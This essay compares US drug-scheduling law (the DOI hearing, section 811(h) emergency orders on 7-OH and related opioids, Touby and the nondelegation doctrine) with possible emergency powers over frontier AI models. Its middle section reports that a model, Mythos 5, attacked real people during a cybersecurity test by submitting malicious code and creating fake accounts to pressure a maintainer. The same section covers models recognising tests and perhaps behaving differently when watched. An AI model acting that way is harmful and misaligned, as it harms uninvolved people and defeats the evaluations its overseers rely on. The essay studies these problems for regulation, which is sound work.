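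Eight of the opponents' nine witnesses testified that scheduling would harm research. Several said that a Schedule I registration would take about a year to obtain, and Ramos had only two years of funding left. According to SSDP's *DEA Judge Backs Federal Ban On 2 Research Chemicals*, this was the first DEA scheduling case to consider such harm formally. Soeffing accepted that scheduling DOI would damage current research, particularly Ramos's, but ruled that the damage was legally irrelevant. Harm to research is not one of the eight factors, and the court in *Grinspoon* had held that Congress already weighed it when it wrote the criteria for Schedule I.

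The recommendation does not bind the DEA Administrator, who makes the final decision. Rush told Psychedelics Today that federal judges may be more receptive to later challenges now that Chevron deference is gone. By late September 2026, DEA had proposed putting five more psychedelics, all tryptamines, in Schedule I. One of them has FDA "breakthrough therapy" status as a treatment for postpartum depression (Jaster, 2026, *DEA Schedule I Proposal Would Criminalize Compound With Breakthrough Therapy Status*). FDA gives that status to drugs whose early results suggest a substantial improvement on existing treatments. Students for Sensible Drug Policy (SSDP) has asked DEA to withdraw the proposal (Murti, 2026, *SSDP Urges DEA to Protect Psychedelic Research in Federal Register Public Comment*).

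### Whether the schedules match measured harm

The best-known attempt to compare drug laws with harm is Nutt, King and Phillips (2010), published the year after the British government dismissed David Nutt, a psychiatrist, as chair of its drugs advisory council. A panel of specialists scored 20 drugs on 16 kinds of harm, nine to the user and seven to other people, and then weighted each kind by its importance. Alcohol scored highest, with 72 points out of 100, followed by heroin with 55 and crack cocaine with 54. Tobacco scored 26, cannabis 20, ecstasy 9 and LSD 7. *Drug Harms in the UK* concluded that Britain's legal classes had little relation to harm.

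The American schedules match these scores poorly too. Alcohol and tobacco are outside the system, while LSD and ecstasy are in Schedule I. Cocaine and methamphetamine (33 points) are a step lower, in Schedule II, because they have accepted medical uses. Part of the mismatch is deliberate, since Congress did not design the schedules to rank drugs by harm.

Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011) argue in *Basing Drug Scheduling Decisions on Scientific Ranking of Harmfulness* that ranking drugs by a single harm score cannot be the basis for scheduling that its supporters want. How much harm a drug causes depends on who takes it, how they take it and what the law does about it. Alcohol scores so high partly because it is legal and hundreds of times more people drink than use heroin. The weights also reflect a small panel's value judgments, and another panel could reasonably weight deaths more and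 crime less. Even a perfect score would not measure how much of the harm a ban would prevent.

But the panel published its criteria and weights, so critics could see where they disagreed. FDA relies on professional judgment, which gives outsiders much less to examine. An AI agency could publish its criteria and weights too, even if it treated the total score as only one input to a decision.

### The eight factors for an AI system

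Some of the factors have obvious counterparts for AI. Others would need a new definition, and two would be of little use.

| Factor | Counterpart for an AI system | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Potential for abuse | Harm the model could do, through a user or by itself, compared with a reference model | Needs a new measure |
| 2. Pharmacological effect | Capability evaluations of a stated version with stated tools | Clear counterpart |
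| 3. State of knowledge | Who tested the model, with what access, and what they left out | Clear counterpart |
| 4. History of abuse | Incident reports and misuse that the developer detected | Clear counterpart, but only once people use the model |
| 5. Scope, duration and significance | Numbers of users, copies and incidents | Fails for rare, very large harms |
| 6. Risk to public health | Risk to public safety, including infrastructure and security | Needs a new measure |
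| 7. Dependence liability | None that bears on dangerous abilities | Fails |
| 8. Immediate precursor | A model that someone could turn into a restricted one with a little more training | Needs a new measure |

"Abuse" is a poor term for the first factor when it is applied to AI systems. Drug abuse usually harms the user first, but misuse of an AI model mostly harms other people. An autonomous model might also do damage that no user wanted, so the measure would have to cover both misuse and unintended damage.

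The fifth factor suits harms that build up gradually. Officials can learn something about a hallucinogen from eight hundred police encounters over two decades. But if the concern is that a model could help cause one epidemic or shut down a power grid, a count of past incidents could stay at zero until that happened.

Some people become dependent on chatbots, and legislators may want to regulate that, but dependence has little to do with whether a model can break into a network. A more useful seventh factor would be how well people can supervise the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, works on this and calls it monitorability. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) defines it as the extent to which an AI agent "can be caught when it does something undesirable".

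Chemists know which compounds are precursors to which drugs, but almost any capable model with public weights could be the starting point for a more dangerous one. The law would therefore need to limit how much extra training a model could require and still count as a precursor.

The eight factors do not include benefits. The CSA considers a drug's benefits mainly through accepted medical use, and it gives no weight to DOI's value to science because DOI has no value to patients. An AI statute that copied the eight factors would have the same gap, and an agency might restrict a model that speeds up vaccine research without considering that research. A ninth factor covering benefits could fix this fairly easily.

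### Claude Mythos 5.2 as a test case

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, new in November 2026, shows how the factors might work on a current frontier model.

Under factors 1 and 2, an agency would have to assess both what the model can do and what it tends to do, a distinction that has no equivalent for drugs. A new version could be better than the last one at breaking into networks but less likely to do it unprompted.

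A new model has no history of its own, but an earlier version, Mythos 5, does. AISI (2026) reports that during one of its cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. It submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Under factors 4 and 5, this is one serious incident that caused no real-world harm and involved an earlier version.

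For factor 6, an agency could start from the safety assessment that Anthropic published with the model. The agency should give the assessment some weight because Anthropic knows the model best, but Anthropic also wants to sell it. Factor 8 matters less while Anthropic keeps the model's weights private, since outsiders cannot train the model into something else.

An agency that reasoned as Soeffing did about DOI could probably designate Mythos 5.2, because the model is closely related to one with a bad record, it probably has the same dangerous abilities, and nobody has proved it safe. An agency that required evidence of actual harm could not designate it, though both agencies would have considered every factor. The list of factors directs officials to the right kinds of evidence, but the outcome depends on how much evidence the law requires and who has to supply it.

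### Why a model is harder to test than a molecule

A pure sample of DOI activates the same receptors in every competent laboratory, although results in animals vary with the dose and the design of the experiment. A model's measured ability depends much more on the tester, because the wording of the instructions, the time allowed and the tools provided can all change the result. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 systems, and techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* highlights its finding that scaffolding remains a key factor in performance. Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it plan, use tools and check its own work. Someone can improve the scaffolding after an evaluation without changing the model's weights.

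A single score can also hide how much a model's performance varies from one try to the next. This variation matters to a hospital, which needs even the model's worst answers to be good, and to a criminal, who needs only one success and can retry as often as he likes. If a model completes an attack on 5% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. An evaluator who ran the test only three times would probably see no successful attack.

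A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that when AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model acts as intended. Taylor and colleagues say that many of the properties that make models easy to oversee are weakening, some faster than they expected.

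The 96% figure does not show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test. A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing that it is, and a well-behaved model might notice the test and carry on as normal. Anthropic tried to measure more directly whether the suspicion affected the model's behaviour. Its investigators used interpretability tools, which give partial readings of a model's internal states, on transcripts from its automated behaviour audits. Each transcript was then scored from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected the suspicion of a test to a choice the model made.

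*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The post's main criticism is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the suspicion changed behaviour. Without this estimate, an agency would not know how far to discount a good result.

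Evidence from the July incident suggests that bad behaviour in a test does not mean less when the model thinks nothing is real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, and recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

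If they are right, behavioural tests of AI resemble self-administration tests of hallucinogens, because a bad result is strong evidence and a clean one is much weaker evidence. The reasons differ, though. Self-administration tests fail to detect why people take LSD, but the rats are not concealing anything. A model that behaves well only when observed could pass a behavioural test, so the test would be wrong in the cases that matter most.

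### What better testing could fix

Repeated testing reduces uncertainty due to chance. If a model shows no failures in *n* independent runs, the evaluator can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean runs the limit is 0.1%, which would still allow 1,000 failures a day if people used the model a million times daily. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, more runs give a more precise estimate of its behavior in tests but don't show how it behaves in ordinary use.

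Better elicitation, meaning more effort to draw out what a model can do, would narrow the gap between testers and attackers. An evaluator could give its staff the tools, time and extra training runs that a well-funded criminal would have, and report the best result alongside the average. Such tests can still establish only the minimum a model can do, because another month's work might have found more. That minimum is often enough to justify restricting a model, but clearing one requires an upper limit on what it can do, which is much harder to establish.

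Measuring a model's internal states may eventually help with test awareness. If researchers can find the state that corresponds to suspecting a test, they can try to suppress it and see whether the model behaves worse. This would supply the estimate that cheema wants from Anthropic. The work is promising, but the readings are partial, and outsiders cannot take them without access to the weights.

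The remaining option is to shift the burden of proof. Drug law already requires a company that wants to sell a medicine to show that it is safe and effective. Until the company does so, the lack of trials counts against the drug, as it did against DOI. An AI law could presume that a model is dangerous if it matches or exceeds a designated model on agreed tests, unless the developer proves otherwise.

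This would protect the public against weak tests, but the presumption would apply to almost every new frontier model, since nearly all of them match or exceed the last one. Developers would then have to prove a negative with the same imperfect tools. A narrower version seems more workable. The developer would have to meet a stated failure rate in tests that the evaluator designs and keeps secret, and show by measuring the model's internals that suspicion of being tested does not explain the result. Until it did both, it could release the model only to users it can identify and cut off.

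## Temporary scheduling and the speed of emergency action

Eighteen months passed between DEA's proposal to ban DOI and the judge's recommendation. The delay probably did little harm, since hardly anyone was taking the drug. When a new drug is spreading quickly, DEA can instead schedule it temporarily under section 811(h) of title 21, which involves no hearing, requires much less evidence and gives HHS no veto.

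### The steps in section 811(h)

The U.S. Code sets out the procedure:

1. DEA finds that putting a substance in Schedule I is "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". The Act does not define an imminent hazard.
2. For this finding, DEA considers only three of the eight factors: the history and current pattern of abuse, its scope, duration and significance, and the risk to public health. Relevant evidence includes actual abuse, diversion from legal supplies, and secret manufacture, import or distribution.
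3. DEA notifies HHS and must consider its comments, but HHS cannot block the order.
4. DEA publishes a notice with its grounds in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. It must then wait at least 30 days from the public notice or the notice to HHS, whichever is later.
5. DEA issues the order. It can use only Schedule I, even if a lower schedule would suit the drug better.
6. The order expires after two years. DEA can extend it by up to a year while an ordinary scheduling proceeding is under way.
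7. Nobody can challenge the order directly in court, although the Supreme Court accepted in *Touby v. United States* (1991) that a defendant may attack it as a defence to prosecution.

For temporary scheduling, Congress dropped the factors used to predict harm, such as pharmacology and dependence, and kept those that mostly concern harm already observed. This makes sense in an emergency, because police and hospitals may already have records of drug seizures and deaths, while new laboratory studies take time.

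DEA sometimes goes beyond the record, however. In 2026 it used its temporary scheduling power on MGM-16, a potent synthetic opioid, without evidence that consumers could buy it. The Congressional Research Service's *Temporary Control of 7-Hydroxymitragynine (7-OH) and Related Substances* (2026) explains that DEA had found only a vendor's website listing it for future sale. DEA argued that banning its close relative MGM-15 alone would "create a regulatory loophole that manufacturers are already poised to exploit". An emergency law for AI would need to explicitly allow this kind of reasoning, since its main purpose would be to act before the first disaster.

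Congress added section 811(h) in 1984 because the ordinary route was too slow. A Senate report estimated that scheduling a dangerous new drug typically took 6 to 12 months after police identified it, and sellers used the gap to market close copies of banned drugs. A temporary order originally lasted one year, with a possible six-month extension. Congress doubled both periods in 2012. In 2014 it created a similar power to schedule new anabolic steroids temporarily, even without an imminent hazard.

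Even three years can be too short for DEA to gather the evidence for permanent control, as it was for the 2018 order on fentanyl-related substances.

### 7-OH, from recommendation to order

7-hydroxymitragynine (7-OH) is an opioid that occurs in trace amounts in kratom, a Southeast Asian tree whose leaves people have long used as a stimulant and a remedy. Manufacturers can also make it from mitragynine, a more plentiful compound in the leaves. Petrol stations and smoke shops sell concentrated 7-OH as tablets, gummies and drinks. The Congressional Research Service, summarising findings from the National Institute on Drug Abuse, reports that 7-OH can slow breathing, as other opioids do in an overdose. The institute says researchers have not found this effect with kratom leaves or mitragynine.

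DEA first tried to ban 7-OH in 2016, together with mitragynine, which would in effect have banned kratom. It published its notice on 31 August and received numerous objections. DEA withdrew the notice 43 days later, on 13 October, in its *Withdrawal of Notice of Intent to Temporarily Place Mitragynine and 7-Hydroxymitragynine* (2016). Section 811(h) does not require DEA to invite public comments, but the waiting period gave kratom users time to object.

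HHS recommended action on certain 7-OH products in July 2025, when few harms had been recorded. Venable's *FDA Announces Plan to Restrict 7-OH Opioid Products* (2025), a law firm's note, counted no confirmed deaths from 7-OH alone and only 53 calls to poison centres over three months. It argued that relying mainly on animal and receptor studies would depart from DEA's practice of acting on deaths, seizures and hospital visits.

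The table follows 7-OH and three related opioids: mitragynine pseudoindoxyl (MGPI), MGM-15 and MGM-16.

| Date | 7-OH | The three related opioids |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | HHS recommends scheduling certain products | |
| 15 December 2025 | | DEA notifies HHS that it plans a temporary order |
| 20 January 2026 | | HHS replies that it has no objection |
| 1 July 2026 | DEA announces a notice with a concentration threshold | DEA announces a notice with no threshold |
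| 6 July | The notice appears in the Federal Register | The notice appears in the Federal Register |
| 26 August | HHS extends comments on the threshold to 10 September | DEA's order puts all three in Schedule I |
| 9 October | The Justice Department announces a new notice with revised thresholds | It announces new notices, with thresholds for MGPI only |
| 14 October | The new notice appears in the Federal Register | The August order remains in force |
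| 4 December | DEA files its order | DEA files orders to replace the August one |
| 9 December | The order is due to take effect | MGPI is due to move to the order with thresholds |

When DEA (2026) announced the July notices, it cited the spread of concentrated products through ordinary shops and called their effects "highly unpredictable". Unpredictability is a weak reason for an emergency order, because nobody can predict the effects of a new drug very well. Filter's *Of Course 7-OH and Cychlorphine Fit Schedule I Criteria* objects that all new drugs fit the criteria for Schedule I. An AI agency could also cite unpredictability to justify an emergency order on almost any new frontier model.

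By then, though, DEA also had stronger evidence than in 2025. Diaz (2026), in *DEA Reevaluates Regulations on 7-OH and Other Kratom-Linked Opioids*, writes that poison centres received 593 reports of 7-OH exposure in 2025 and 901 in the first half of 2026. The December order cites 169 reports to FDA since 2023, including 21 that involved deaths, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Schedules Dec. 9 Effective Date...* (2026). Those reports do not establish that 7-OH alone caused every death.

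### What happened to the August order

DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026) put MGPI, MGM-15 and MGM-16 in Schedule I at any concentration, from 26 August 2026 to 26 August 2028. The October notices did not suspend the August order, and Diaz reports that its controls continue until DEA issues new orders.

The December orders split the group. One covers MGPI and 7-OH, sets thresholds, and lasts until 9 December 2028, while MGM-15 and MGM-16 stay in Schedule I until the original August date. EconoTimes notes that the documents do not fully explain how the old and new controls fit together.

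Under these orders, concentrated MGPI could remain under temporary control for two years and 105 days before DEA used its one-year extension. Section 811(h) sets a two-year limit but does not address whether a second order restarts that period. An AI law should settle this point, because an agency that can renew an emergency order by reissuing it may never need to finish the ordinary process.

### Why DEA added thresholds

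Kratom leaves naturally contain some 7-OH, so a ban without a threshold would have covered the plant. DEA's July notice set the limit at 0.05% 7-OH for kratom itself. For extracts, pills and other processed products, the limit was either 0.05% or 1 milligram in the whole article.

The August order had no such limit for MGPI, because DEA treated it as an artificial product. HHS later found evidence that traces may occur in some kratom products, though it described the science as "still evolving". The American Kratom Association, a trade group, had already sued in August. Law360's *Kratom Group Says DEA Order Could Snare Natural Wares* reports that the group asked a federal judge to rule that the controls do not apply to compounds that occur naturally in the leaf.

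The group backed part of the crackdown. In *The DEA Is Cracking Down on Kratom*, its senior policy fellow told Cara (2026) that it supported banning the synthetic products. That position is consistent with concern for safety, but the ban would also remove competitors to traditional kratom.

Under the December order, a product falls in Schedule I if it meets either of two tests:

- 7-OH, MGPI or the two together exceed 1 milligram per gram of a solid, or per millilitre of a liquid.
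- The product contains less than 100 times as much mitragynine as 7-OH and MGPI.

The concentration limit for solids is 0.1%, twice the July figure for the plant. The ratio catches products that a manufacturer has diluted. For example, a gram of powder with 10 milligrams of mitragynine and 0.2 milligrams of 7-OH is well below the limit but is banned because its ratio is 50.

HHS designed the tests to separate enriched products from ordinary kratom, and Associated Press' *Trump officials issue a ban on synthetic kratom* (2026) reports that the ban spares products made from the plant. Some natural products may still fail the ratio test, however. EconoTimes gives DEA's estimate that natural 7-OH generally makes up less than 2% of kratom's alkaloids, the family of compounds that includes mitragynine. If 7-OH made up 1.5% of them, mitragynine would have to make up an impossible 150% to pass, so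 a natural product can pass only if 7-OH is below 1% of its alkaloids. Ordinary leaves may be well below that level, but the 2% estimate does not guarantee it.

### SR-17018 and the cost to research

On 27 August, DEA published another emergency order, covering SR-17018 and related synthetic opioids. The campaigners who had fought the listing of DOI objected again. Students for Sensible Drug Policy's *DEA Ignores Legal Challenge, Moves Forward With Emergency Schedule I Placement* (2026) describes SR-17018 as the product of publicly funded research into safer treatments for pain and opioid dependence. It warns that the order could obstruct that work and says DEA went ahead despite the group's formal request.

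A temporary order gives researchers less protection than ordinary scheduling because section 811(h) provides no hearing. In the DOI case, Soeffing ruled that damage to research was legally irrelevant, but the researchers could at least describe it at a hearing.

Consulting HHS does not fill this gap. HHS checked whether anyone had approval to market MGPI, MGM-15 or MGM-16 as a drug, or permission to test them in people. That check would miss a laboratory using a compound in cells or mice, where most drug research begins.

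Laboratories may also have too little time to register before an order takes effect. DEA gave notice of the SR-17018 order on 1 July, 57 days before issuing it. Witnesses in the DOI case said that a Schedule I registration takes about a year, so a laboratory that applied on the day of the notice could expect to stop work for roughly ten months. Congress created a faster route in 2025 for some federally funded research.

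SR-17018 may still be unsafe to sell. A compound can be both a useful research tool and a dangerous street drug, and an emergency order that exempted registered laboratories for the first year would restrict the street drug with little harm to research. DEA has no obvious way to write such an order under section 811(h). An AI statute could include a similar exemption from the start by letting accredited evaluators keep working with a suspended model, since they are the people most likely to find out whether the suspension was justified.

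### How long the emergency route takes

The 30-day wait is only a small part of the time temporary scheduling takes. For O-desmethyltramadol, another opioid in the next table, DEA notified HHS on 27 May 2025, published its notice on 24 June 2026 and issued its order on 12 August 2026 (DEA, 2026).

| Case | Days before the first notice | Days from notice to control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGPI, MGM-15 and MGM-16 | 36 + 167 = 203 | 51 | 254 |
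| O-desmethyltramadol | 393 | 49 | 442 |
| 7-OH | At least 340 | 100 + 56 = 156 | At least 496 |

The count starts on the day DEA notified HHS, except for 7-OH, where it starts with the HHS recommendation. HHS made that recommendation in July 2025, and the 7-OH figures count from the last day of that month, so the true totals may be up to 30 days longer.

In all three cases, most of the time passed before the public notice. For the group of three, 203 of the 254 days, or 80%, came before it. Abolishing the 30-day wait would have saved at most 12% of the total. DEA spent far longer deciding whether to act and preparing its case. Even the fastest case took a little over eight months, which is within the 6 to 12 months that Congress considered too slow in 1984.

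AI developers can release several models in that time. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) that Google had released four models in seven weeks. Seven weeks, or 49 days, is also the shortest interval in the table between DEA's notice and its order. Some of those releases were presumably variants that would not need separate decisions, but an order that named only one of them could soon be out of date.

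Abilities also change quickly. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how efficiently AI models use computing power when they choose experiments on AI research tasks. That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If a doubling takes 91 days, the improvement over *t* days is 2^(t/91):

- Over the 30-day wait, 2^(30/91) ≈ 1.26, an improvement of about 26%.
- Over the 254 days that DEA took for the three opioids, 2^(254/91) ≈ 6.9.

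The second period ran from December 2025 to August 2026, within the dates the trend covers, so no forecast is needed. A system that chooses experiments well is not necessarily dangerous, and other abilities may improve at different rates. But an agency that took 254 days to act on a careful evaluation would be regulating with badly outdated evidence.

If an agency had opened a case on Mythos 5 in mid-July 2026, around the time of the attack during AISI's test, and taken 254 days, it would have finished in late March 2027, months after Mythos 5.2 appeared in November 2026.

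### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

The federal government has already taken emergency action against AI models, and it acted much faster than DEA does. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models were available again 19 days later, on 1 July. If Commerce had been acting under section 811(h) and had published its notice on 12 June, it could not have issued an order until 12 July.

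Export law lets the Commerce Department act quickly because it omits most of the procedure the CSA requires. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the department can require a licence before a company transfers a technology abroad or to certain foreign nationals. It can impose that requirement in a letter to a single company, as it did with Nvidia's AI chips in 2022.

| | Temporary scheduling | Commerce's export controls |
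|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Imminent hazard to public safety | National security and foreign policy |
| Published reasons | DEA must publish its grounds | Commerce can act by private letter |
| Wait before acting | At least 30 days | None required |
| Duration | Two years, plus up to one more | No fixed limit; 19 days in this case |
| Route of appeal | No direct review, but a defendant can challenge the order | Appeal within Commerce; the Act excludes ordinary judicial review of agency decisions |

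The most important difference is probably the legal basis. DEA must find that a substance threatens public safety and explain why. Export law concerns who should have access to a technology, which is a poor test of whether a model is too dangerous to use. A model could be seriously dangerous even if only Americans used it, and the government could want to keep a harmless one from a rival.

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the start of a licensing system in practice. That would be a large change to make through a power designed for exports, without a public procedure for deciding which models need permission. A company that depends on the government's goodwill for its next release may also be reluctant to challenge an order it considers unlawful.

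The episode shows that officials can reverse a suspension quickly when the developer runs the model on its own servers. A mistaken order might keep customers and Anthropic from using the models for several weeks, but the models would still exist afterwards.

### An emergency power designed for AI

The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would create a separate statute for emergency orders and graduated responses. Graduated responses would be a clear improvement on section 811(h), under which the DEA must choose between Schedule I and no emergency control.

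An agency could match its emergency response to the evidence and the danger. When the evidence is weak, it might order a developer to preserve its records and give evaluators access. With stronger evidence, it could forbid the developer to publish the weights, or limit the model to identifiable users. It would require full withdrawal only if even those users might cause serious harm, or if the model was acting dangerously by itself. These steps would let officials respond to an early warning without treating it as proof of a disaster.

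The kratom orders show that acting quickly and waiting both carry risks. DEA controlled MGPI 105 days before the date set for 7-OH, but the earlier order had no threshold and may have made some natural kratom illegal. The slower process for 7-OH gave HHS time to revise its thresholds, but poison centres had received 901 reports about 7-OH in the first 181 days of 2026. At that rate, another 105 days meant about 520 more (901 ÷ 181 × 105). Not every report involves an injury, and an earlier ban would not have prevented them all, but the delay still allowed some harm.

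A shorter order reduces the cost of mistakenly suspending a harmless model. The formula for the evaluator's veto, p > C/(C + H), still applies, but the cost C now depends on how long the order lasts. Suppose that suspending a harmless model costs $10 million a day, that a dangerous one would do $10 billion of damage (H), and that officials will know which it is by the time the order ends.

- For a 14-day order, C is $140 million, so it is worthwhile if p, the chance that the model is dangerous, is above about 1.4%.
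- For a two-year order, C is $7.3 billion, so p would have to be above about 42%.

These figures are invented, but they support letting an AI agency act on limited evidence for days rather than years. This works only if renewal is difficult. If the agency could renew a 14-day order repeatedly without new evidence, it could keep the order in force for two years under a much lower standard of proof. The first renewal should therefore require a finding from the independent evaluator, and later ones should require progress towards an ordinary designation.

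Drug law's advance notice is harder to apply to AI. It lets shops remove affected products before possession becomes a crime, and in 2016 it gave the public a chance to stop a ban on kratom. But a developer given 30 days' notice of an order against publishing its model's weights could publish them the same day. For such orders, the agency should act first and hear objections immediately afterwards. If an order would only restrict a model that the developer will keep on its own servers, a few days' notice would usually be safer and would let hospitals and other users prepare for the interruption.

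The agency should also publish its reasons when it acts, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. Congress should not copy the bar on direct judicial review. It is especially unfair to make a developer break an order, and risk prosecution, before a court will consider whether the order is lawful. But review has to be quick to be useful. The June withdrawal lasted 19 days, less time than many courts take to receive the first written arguments. A statute with 14-day orders should therefore require a judge to rule before the agency can renew one.

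## How far Congress may let an agency define a crime

When DEA temporarily schedules a drug, making or selling it becomes a serious federal crime without a vote in Congress. The Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and the courts derive from this the nondelegation doctrine, which forbids Congress to hand that power to another branch. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Touby v. United States* (1991) is the leading case on temporary scheduling, and lawyers arguing over a similar emergency power for AI would probably start from it.

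### The Touby case

The drug in the case was 4-methylaminorex, a stimulant with the street name Euphoria. According to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States*, DEA proposed to put it in Schedule I on 13 August 1987. DEA described it as a secretly made drug that resembled amphetamine and at high doses could cause convulsions, respiratory failure and death. FDA did not object, nobody else commented, and the order took effect on 15 October. DEA later extended the order by six months and made the listing permanent two days before the extension ran out.

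In January 1989, during the extension, police in Wanaque, New Jersey, arrested Daniel and Lyrissa Touby after they bought a television with a counterfeit cashier's cheque. Agents who searched their home the next day found a working drug laboratory. A jury convicted the couple of making and conspiring to make Euphoria, and the court sentenced them to 42 and 27 months in prison. They argued that Congress could not let the Attorney General put the drug in Schedule I in this way, and that he could not delegate that power to DEA. They never disputed that the drug belonged in Schedule I.

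Since 1928, the Supreme Court has allowed Congress to delegate power to an official if it gives the official an "intelligible principle" to follow. This test is easy to pass. The Court has accepted statutes that told officials to recover "excessive profits" from military contractors, to set "fair and equitable" prices, and to license broadcasters in the "public interest". It has struck down delegations on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. The Toubys conceded that "imminent hazard to the public safety" was an intelligible principle, but argued that a rule backed by prison needs more specific guidance.

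The Court said its precedents were unclear on that point, but it did not need to settle the question because section 811(h) would pass even a stricter test. The Attorney General must weigh three factors, follow the section's other steps, and make the three findings that Schedule I always requires. The government had conceded that these findings were required, and this requirement added considerably to the limits on DEA's discretion.

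The Toubys also objected that the Attorney General should not both choose which drugs to ban and prosecute people for making them. They accepted ordinary scheduling, where HHS has a veto. The Court answered that the separation of powers concerns how power is divided among Congress, the President and the courts. The Attorney General and the health secretary both report to the President, so which of them holds the power is a matter of policy. On this reasoning, the nondelegation doctrine does not require an AI law to have an independent evaluator, however useful one would be.

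Their third objection was to the bar on judicial review. The Court held that the bar only postponed a direct challenge, for at most 18 months, and that a defendant could contest the order at trial in the meantime. A temporary order can now last three years, so the wait for a direct challenge can be twice as long as the one the Court accepted.

The decision was unanimous, but Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote separately, joined by Justice Harry Blackmun. He considered the chance to challenge an order during a prosecution a "constitutional necessity", because judicial review keeps an official within the limits Congress set and breaking the official's rule can send someone to prison. An AI statute that made emergency orders unreviewable even at trial would therefore get little support from *Touby*. Marshall also warned that the Due Process Clause may limit how far one official can combine prosecution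 with other functions, an argument the Toubys had not made.

### The MDMA orders that failed

The Toubys' last argument concerned the Attorney General's delegation to DEA. Other defendants had already won on a related point in *United States v. Spain* and *United States v. Caudle*, both from 1987. They were charged under a 1985 order in which DEA used its new temporary power to put MDMA in Schedule I. Federal appeals courts rejected these prosecutions because the Attorney General had not properly passed that power to DEA. He had delegated his CSA functions in 1973, eleven years before Congress created the temporary power.

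In 1987, before DEA proposed the Euphoria order, the Justice Department amended its regulation to state that the delegation covered temporary scheduling. The Toubys therefore had to argue that the Attorney General could not delegate the power at all. That argument was much harder to make, because the CSA lets him delegate "any of his functions" to any officer or employee of his department. The Court found no exception for temporary scheduling.

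The MDMA defendants benefited from a mistake that a short notice in the Federal Register could have prevented. The same mistake could easily happen under an AI law, since Congress would probably give the power to a cabinet secretary, who would pass it to an office with technical staff. If Congress added an emergency power years later, the old delegation might not cover it. DEA could correct its paperwork and apply the new order to later sales, but if a court voided an order against publishing a model's weights, the developer could publish them before the agency issued a valid one.

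### The law since 1991

The Supreme Court has not decided whether Congress must give agencies stricter guidance when they write criminal rules. It came close in *Gundy v. United States* (2019), which concerned the Attorney General's power to apply sex-offender registration rules to people convicted before the rules existed. Four justices upheld the delegation under the ordinary test. Justice Samuel Alito cast the fifth vote but said he was willing to reconsider that test in another case.

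Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Clarence Thomas. He argued that the modern intelligible-principle test has no basis in the Constitution's original meaning. In his view, Congress must make the policy decisions itself, though it may let officials fill in details or find the facts that trigger a rule. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who had not taken part, later wrote that the dissent might deserve further consideration. For a few years, a majority for a stricter test seemed possible.

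That majority did not appear in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), where the Court, with Roberts and Kavanaugh in the majority, voted 6–3 to uphold the charges that telecommunications companies pay to fund subsidised services. *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Sauer, Duva and Lee, 2026) quotes the Court's current test. Congress must set out the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's power, and how much discretion it may leave depends on how broad that power is. A power to ban the main products of a large industry is broad, so a court could reasonably expect more guidance from Congress than it would for a minor technical rule.

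The lower courts disagree about how to treat the question *Touby* left open. Linker and Borden describe three approaches in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*. The Third and Tenth Circuits apply the ordinary test until the Supreme Court tells them otherwise. The Second, Fourth and Fifth have avoided deciding. The Ninth Circuit has ruled that criminal penalties make no difference.

The Ninth Circuit did so in the case of Gregory Pheasant, whom prosecutors charged with riding a dirt bike on federal land at night without a lit taillight. Congress had made it a crime to break the Interior Department's land regulations knowingly and wilfully, and the department had written the taillight rule. Two judges dissented when the court refused to rehear the case (*United States v. Pheasant*, 2025). One of them, Patrick Bumatay, argued that Congress itself must define both the criminal act and the penalty.

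Bumatay's view does not necessarily rule out scheduling. According to Linker and Borden, he accepts that early Congresses let officials specify the objects of an offence Congress had already defined. Naming a prohibited drug or AI model arguably fits that description, although it takes far more judgment than supplying routine details, as early officials did.

On 7 December 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Pheasant's appeal. Reason's *SCOTUS Passes on Another Nondelegation Case; Gorsuch Dissents* (2026) notes that no other justice joined Gorsuch's dissent, and takes this as a sign of limited interest in reviving the nondelegation doctrine. Gorsuch objected that the President and his officials could both write criminal laws and choose whom to prosecute under them. The land statute directs the Interior Department to balance recreation, timber, mining and wildlife. Raw Story's *Rogue Trump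 justice turns on colleagues over president's power to make crimes* (2026) quotes Gorsuch asking who could "intelligibly say" whether a taillight rule falls within such a mandate.

When the Court refuses to hear a case, it does not endorse the lower court's decision. The government had also argued that review was premature because Pheasant had not yet been tried. But in June the Court had also turned away a refrigerants company that wanted it to change or replace the intelligible-principle test, as Law360's *Supreme Court Won't Review HFC Reduction Law* reports.

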